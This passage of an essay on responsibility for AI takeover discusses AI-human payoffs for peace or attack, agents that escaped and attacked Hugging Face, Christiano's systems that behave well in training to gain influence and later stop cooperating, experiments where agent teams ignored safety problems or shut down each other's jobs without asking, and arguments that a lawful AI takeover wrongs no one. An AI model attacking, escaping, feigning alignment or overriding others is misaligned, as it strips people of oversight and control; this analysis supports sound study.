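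Trade could make peace more valuable to both sides. If an AI could sell its work, keep what it earned and rely on courts to enforce its contracts, it and humans would each benefit from the other's survival. Suppose this raises the value of peace from 3 to 6 for both. An AI that expects humans to keep the peace then does better by keeping it too, because it gets 6 instead of the 5 it would get by attacking. But if it expects an attack, it still does better by attacking. If *p* is the probability that humans will keep the peace, the AI expects 6*p* from keeping it and 5*p* + (1 − *p*) from attacking, so peace is at least as good when *p* is 50% or more. Salib and Goldstein favour contracts over a bare promise to treat AI well because humans profit from contracts too, which gives the AI more reason to believe that they will keep to them. An AI with savings could also pay damages if it were sued.

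The main objection is that the AI may stop needing anything from humans. Economists' standard reply is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 100 chips or write 10 reports, and a person can do one of either. The AI gives up ten chips for each report it writes, while the person gives up only one, so both can gain if the person writes reports and the AI trades chips for them.

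This shows that trading is better than ignoring each other, but not that it is better than conquest. The AI would gain by taking the land that feeds a person if a solar farm there would be worth more to it than anything the person could make. In the table, that might raise the value of a successful attack from 5 to 7, and then the AI would attack even if it were certain that humans would keep the peace. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser would break its contracts once doing so produced more paperclips than keeping them. The proposal therefore works best for systems that are strong enough to be dangerous but too weak to win with only small losses, which is close to the condition that Bales thinks a violent takeover would require.

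### When nobody can enforce the judgment

The law can also fail to hold anyone responsible when a system has no owner. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a Harvard group's comparison of AI systems to the animals of medieval England. A harmless chatbot with a known owner is like a Pomeranian, and a riskier system with a known owner, such as a self-driving car, is like a pit bull. Owners are responsible for both. Low-risk systems that nobody controls are like foxes, and dangerous ones with no accountable owner are like wolves. Medieval people killed wolves rather than suing anyone over them.

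Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, similarly argues that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. If an agent copied itself to a rented server and paid the bill from its own account, there might be no owner to find.

A takeover would defeat all of these arrangements, even if everybody knew who had built the system. A court can collect a fine or imprison someone only if banks and guards obey it. An AI system that owns property can be deterred by the threat of losing it only while others can take it away, and by definition no one can do that to the winner of a takeover. The threat of liability would be weak beforehand too, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company is worth $1 trillion, a disaster that costs $10 trillion is no worse for its shareholders than one that costs $1 trillion.

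As a partial remedy, Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe to cases about smaller accidents, while there is still a solvent company to pay. Suppose a careless test causes $1 million of damage, and the same carelessness carried a one in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million, and no court could collect damages after the catastrophe happened. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and experts' estimates differ enormously. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and here they would be a hundred times the compensation.

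California is seeking an injunction against OpenAI. This remedy doesn't require anyone to calculate the damages from a catastrophe. Before another agent escapes, a judge could order the company to change how it tests its models, and would still have the power to enforce that order.

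## Gradual loss of control, with no single agent behind it

California could sue over the Hugging Face attack because it knew whose agents had carried it out. Humans might instead lose control over many years without any agent escaping or anybody breaking a law. In that case, it is hard to say who the defendant would be. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes this gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk and notes that no single agent causes it through a single event.

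*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a company. But these systems also depend on people to do the work, which Kulveit and colleagues think may matter more. If AI does the work instead, the systems will no longer need people, and votes and boycotts will probably lose much of their force too.

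### How people could stop mattering

**The economy.** For over a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to workers. People earn a living by producing things like coffee for others, and spend their earnings on what others produce. A firm that lets AI systems choose its suppliers and investments may beat a rival that waits for a human to check each decision. Young people then have less reason to train for work that AI may soon do, which makes employers depend on AI even more. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before automation is complete, so workers would get little warning. In the milder outcome, people live well on dividends or state payments but have little say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

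**Culture.** Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. Once AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, a harmful ideology could keep spreading even if it ruined the people who believed it. Kulveit and colleagues give the small, early example of Sydney, a moody, manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, the posts became training data, and other companies' models can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

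Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which tax their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. A ruler whose police are machines doesn't have to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems what the law is and how to change it.

People might not be able to rely on one of these systems to protect them from the others. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. That would make it more important that politics didn't fail as well. AI companies would also use their profits to influence the government.

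These mechanisms are tendencies, and their strength is hard to judge. Norway is still a democracy despite its oil wealth. States also support pensioners and disabled people who do no paid work, although partly because working voters want them to. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. If the mechanisms ran their full course, AI systems would hold decisive power over the world's affairs, which would be a takeover even though none of them had set out to gain control.

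### Christiano's two endings

Paul Christiano, whose takeover forecasts appear earlier, described a similar future in *What failure looks like* (2019). It has two parts.

In the first scenario, AI gets very good at reaching goals that are easy to measure. A police force can reduce the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it, and a system trained to reduce that number will learn whichever works better. Investors still own companies, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is changing the world the way they want. People do get richer for a while, so there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

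The second part has villains of a sort, because training may produce some systems that seek influence for themselves. They would score well in training, because behaving well is a good way to be given influence. They would stay useful until a war or disaster left people unable to recover from many automated systems failing at once, and then stop cooperating. Or people might lose control quietly, and generals might discover this when their automated army ignores an order.

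The first part resembles gradual disempowerment, but the two differ in who might be to blame. Christiano was describing what happens if developers fail to make AI systems do what people intend, so somebody may have built a faulty product. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could lose control even if every system did exactly what its user asked, so it might happen without any faulty product.

Carl Shulman complained in the comments that Christiano's essay left readers thinking no robot army would ever seize control. Christiano agreed that robot armies were important to the second part, but he thought common sense would place the blame at the point where everything got out of control, even if the armies came later. Shulman doubted that the period in between would last, because people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to undo the damage. Christiano's view is a good reason to look for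 human wrongdoing in the early years, when people could still have acted differently.

### Could a company or a state have done it?

Even if no individual set out to disempower anyone, an organisation may have. A group agent is an organised collective that counts as an agent in its own right. In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that companies qualify because each has an internal decision structure, which Fourie summarises as an organisation chart and rules for making corporate decisions. When directors vote as the rules require, rather than just talking over lunch, their separate acts and intentions combine into something the company does and intends.

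Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a more exact reason to think that a group can have a mind of its own. Suppose three members of a hospital board are deciding whether to let an AI system run the emergency department. They agree to adopt it if and only if it is as accurate as the staff and the staff could take over again if it failed.

| | Is it accurate enough? | Could staff take over again? | Adopt it? |
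|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. If the board wants to be able to give reasons for its decisions, it can vote on the conditions and accept whatever follows. It will then adopt the system, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. If there are three conditions and each member doubts a different one, every condition passes by two votes to one, and the board adopts a system that every member opposes.

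The trouble can also arise without majority voting. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, cites proofs that a rational group generally can't settle each question just by looking at what its members think about that question. To predict what the hospital will do, an observer has to know the board's view, which may be nobody's personal view. List adds that economists explain firms, and scholars of international relations explain states, by treating them as agents with goals. He takes this as evidence that such agents are real, and he reasons the same way about machines.

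List thinks a group agent must have moral judgement, knowledge and control to be fit for blame, much as a person must. Many companies have ethics committees and compliance departments, and outsiders can argue with these companies and sometimes change what they do. His example of why blaming groups matters is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. If people could blame only individuals, they would have to leave much of the blame for the sinking unassigned.

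List suggests that a group agent is already a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of chips. If a company can meet the three conditions, he sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't. He would let powerful AI systems make high-stakes decisions only if they, or people who legally represent them, were fit to be held responsible.

Toni Erskine, who studies international relations, made the same comparison in 2024 but gave more weight to the differences. She distinguishes flesh-and-blood, institutional and synthetic agents. She counts a state as a moral agent because it can reflect on its aims and revise them, which she thinks existing AI systems can't do. She worries that if officials treat a machine as a responsible agent, they will feel less responsible for decisions such as going to war.

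### Do only the members act?

Manuel Velasquez denies that companies have intentions of their own. In 1983, as Fourie reports, he argued that a company's actions always originate in its members, whose intentions it shapes and carries out. In 2003 he added that beliefs and intentions literally exist only in a conscious mind, and that people ascribe them to companies by analogy or for legal convenience. Searle says much the same about computers.

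Velasquez has a good reply to the hospital case. Ada, Ben and Chloe knew the voting rule, saw the result and could have voted again, so if they let a system they all opposed go ahead, each of them bears some responsibility. List accepts that members can be responsible if they carry out a decision, authorise it or design the organisation that makes it. He denies only that their combined responsibility must always equal what a single person would bear for the same act. It probably does in a board of three, but it may not in a ferry company with thousands of employees, some of whom inherited bad procedures from people who had retired.

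Automation sharpens the disagreement. Suppose a company replaces its managers, its lawyers and finally its ethics committee with AI systems. On Velasquez's view, the company would still have owners but hardly anyone left to act, unless the machines had real intentions. List considers the worry that companies can respond to moral argument only because their human members can. If that were true, a company would become harder to reason with as it automated, and eventually it would no longer be fit for blame. He answers that it matters whether the company responds, not how, so suitable machines could take over this role from humans. But someone would have to build machines that respond to moral argument, and competition gives companies little reason to do so.

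Under either view, no single agent is to blame for gradual disempowerment as a whole. A company might be to blame for recklessly dismissing its staff, or a state for automating its police. But humans would lose control because thousands of competing companies and states did such things, and these share no board, beliefs or plan. List says that the pedestrians in a street at a given moment are not a group agent, because treating them as one explains nothing. The world economy is better organised than pedestrians in a street, but nobody could ask it to give reasons for what it does.

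### When are many copies one agent?

If copies of one AI model ran half the world's companies, they might not form a single agent that could be blamed for the loss of control. An agent needs beliefs and goals that together guide its actions. The copies would share the same training and much the same dispositions, but experiments in 2026 suggest that this isn't enough to give them such beliefs and goals as a group.

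Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single Claude model with a team of nine copies of it, one manager and eight programmers. Each had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In the exercise, patients died if the program missed their sepsis. The instructions asked for a program that caught 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, and five points or less with the two weakest.

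The manager had divided the work into eight pieces, and the copies mostly stuck to their own. They were less likely to test the whole program, and when they noticed that it would miss sick patients, they more often ignored the problem or left it to somebody else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help a stranger. Differences in testing the program, noticing the problem and trying to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained them less well.

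The most effective remedy was to make one copy responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write a shared safety document. Asking the copies to review one another's work didn't reliably help. The copies acted more like one careful agent when somebody gave them a decision structure, which fits French's view of companies.

In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent worked for a different person, as agents in a real economy would. When agents working for researchers had to share a limited computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent serving everyone achieved 64%. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running some other models shut down or shrank one another's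 jobs without asking, several times per run. Working for different people may explain some of this, since humans with rival clients also get in each other's way.

In an exercise set in a medical clinic, the facts that made a patient's case urgent sometimes arrived in several separate calls. When a team of Opus 5 agents failed to book such a patient in time, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80% of cases. A human clinic would still be to blame if the receptionist who knew wasn't the one who made bookings. But a human clinic has managers whose job is to make sure information reaches the right person. If nobody has that job, it is less clear that the group knew what one of its members knew.

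Even identical agents with identical information can fail to coordinate, because they may all make the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups running the model Sol completed about five jobs on average when all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, and more than seven when each saw a different number.

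AI systems don't need to share a model to count as one agent, and sharing one is not enough. Many copies would count as one agent if they pooled what they knew, settled their disagreements and acted on the result even when it left some of them worse off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came fairly close, since they left each other messages and some gave up their own scores to help the rest. Copies working for rival companies, each doing what its owner asks, would be much further from being one agent.

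### If everyone did a little

The remaining possibility is that responsibility is spread over a huge number of people and firms. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a way to measure how much of it each contributor has. Their degree of responsibility is

1 / (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this contribution became critical, meaning that the outcome would depend on it. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, any supporter could have reversed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other supporters would have to switch before one person's vote decided the matter, so each has a degree of 1/6.

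Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that people lose their influence over the economy if at least 600 of the 1,000 largest firms replace their staff with AI, and that all 1,000 do. For any one firm's choice to change the outcome, 400 of the others would have to keep their staff. Each firm's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/401, or about 0.25%. If exactly 600 firms had replaced their staff, each of them would have had a degree of responsibility of 1.

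This is a sensible measure of how critical each firm was, but a bad way to share out guilt. An executive could make the firm look less responsible by persuading its rivals to automate too. The degrees also add up to about 2.5 in the first case and 600 in the second, rather than to one. And the measure counts the changes needed to make a firm decisive but ignores their size, so a small shop could look half as responsible as the largest AI company in the world. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one person casts eight votes for the winner and another casts three. The first has a degree of 1. The second has a degree of 1/2, because those three votes would become decisive after a single change, if the first voter split the eight evenly. The second voter's degree would still be 1/2 with only one vote against the first voter's thousand.

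Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility, defining blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should expect given what it knows. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, illustrates this with a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, if a firm deciding whether to automate thinks there is a 99% chance that all 1,000 firms will automate and a 1% chance that exactly 600 will, itself included, its degree of blame is (0.99 × 1/401) + (0.01 × 1), or about 1.2%. The small chance of being decisive makes its degree of blame about five times what it would be if it were certain that every other firm would automate.

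Derek Parfit thought such calculations could miss what is wrong with taking part. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom turns a dial a thousand times on his own victim. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but by the end the pain is terrible. In a second version, each torturer instead presses a button once, which turns the dial by one step for every victim. The victims suffer just as much, but each torturer can truthfully say that he made nobody's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought these "harmless torturers" were clearly acting wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together do great harm. Shelly Kagan replied in 2011 that some turn of the dial must make a difference the victim would notice. If so, each torturer risks making that difference, and the ordinary reason against risking harm is enough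 to explain why he acts wrongly.

Either way, "my part made no difference" is a poor excuse for the torturers but a better one for most people in a gradual loss of control. The torturers know the combined effect of their buttons, gain nothing worth having and could easily stop. Someone who asks an AI system about a rash at midnight gets help she may not be able to get elsewhere, and has no particular reason to think her question could affect democracy. A small firm that refuses to automate may go bankrupt, and its customers will move to a firm that has automated.

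The comparison with the torturers is much closer for people who understand the pattern and have real power over it. Kulveit and colleagues mention AI companies that oppose regulation to protect their profits, and states that race each other for military advantage. An executive who has read the argument, finds it plausible and lobbies against any limit can't plead ignorance, and competition doesn't force every firm to lobby to survive. How much blame the executive deserves depends partly on how plausible the argument is.

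People might also be to blame for failing to organise. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of strangers can be responsible for this. If several passengers on a train watch one man slowly kill another, and could easily stop him together, they can't excuse themselves by saying that they weren't an organised group. But Held's argument depends on it being obvious what the group should do. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. For now, people can reasonably blame governments for not looking for a plan, but not for failing to carry one out.

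### Would a lawful takeover wrong anyone?

All this assumes that losing control would be bad. Some people doubt that it would be if AI systems gained power by working, trading and obeying the law. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) makes the practical argument that AI systems with legal freedoms would have less reason to deceive people or escape. Salib and Goldstein argue something similar about property and contracts. Barnett has since argued that peaceful human disempowerment needn't be a moral loss. Barnett points out that parents accept that their children will grow up, become powerful and want different things, and that many of Europe's landowning aristocrats still did well after losing their dominance during the Industrial Revolution. Barnett also thinks that if an AI system has the kind of mind that would entitle a human to freedom, denying it freedom because it is made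 of silicon is mere prejudice.

In the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, a defender of this view imagines robots that behave, enjoy themselves and suffer exactly as humans do. If these robots lawfully earned most of the world's wealth, the defender finds it hard to see whom they would have wronged, and so thinks people who fear a peaceful takeover should explain how the one they fear is different. The defender admits that it might be different if the machines felt nothing, because they could then fill the galaxy with a magnificent civilisation that had no value to anyone.

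A critic in the same discussion agrees that such robots should be free to grow rich, but thinks the question is about their creators' duties. If an oracle told you that the babies in your nursery would one day run the world, you would raise them with unusual care. On this view, humans could wrong future people by creating careless successors, even if the successors never wronged anyone.

AI systems might also harm people without breaking any law. They might lobby for permission to build factories that heat the planet until humans can't live on it, or buy up farmland for data centres while people go hungry. Barnett would object to any outcome in which large numbers of people starved, but expects AI to create so much wealth that dividends, welfare and charity could easily support everyone. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt this, since welfare depends on governments still having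 some reason to provide it. Laws also offer less protection if the owners of the new wealth have paid for them, or if AI systems have drafted them.

The aristocrats are an imperfect comparison too. They lost power to other humans, whose wages rose because employers needed them. One reply to Barnett points out that developers can copy AI workers cheaply, which would push the AIs' wages down to the cost of running them, so it isn't obvious how AIs would lawfully come to own most of the world. Human owners would keep the profits unless they also handed over control.

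Consent is the strongest defence of a peaceful takeover, but it is easy to overstate. A woman who sells her shares to an AI system agrees to that sale, but not to living in a world where nearly everyone has sold theirs, just as no one who buys a car agrees to a traffic jam. Each sale may wrong nobody, yet together the sales could leave humanity with no say in its future, which Bales calls disenfranchisement. People could give better consent by deciding together, with good information and a real chance to refuse. Even then, they could consent only for themselves, and a permanent transfer of power would also bind everyone born after it.
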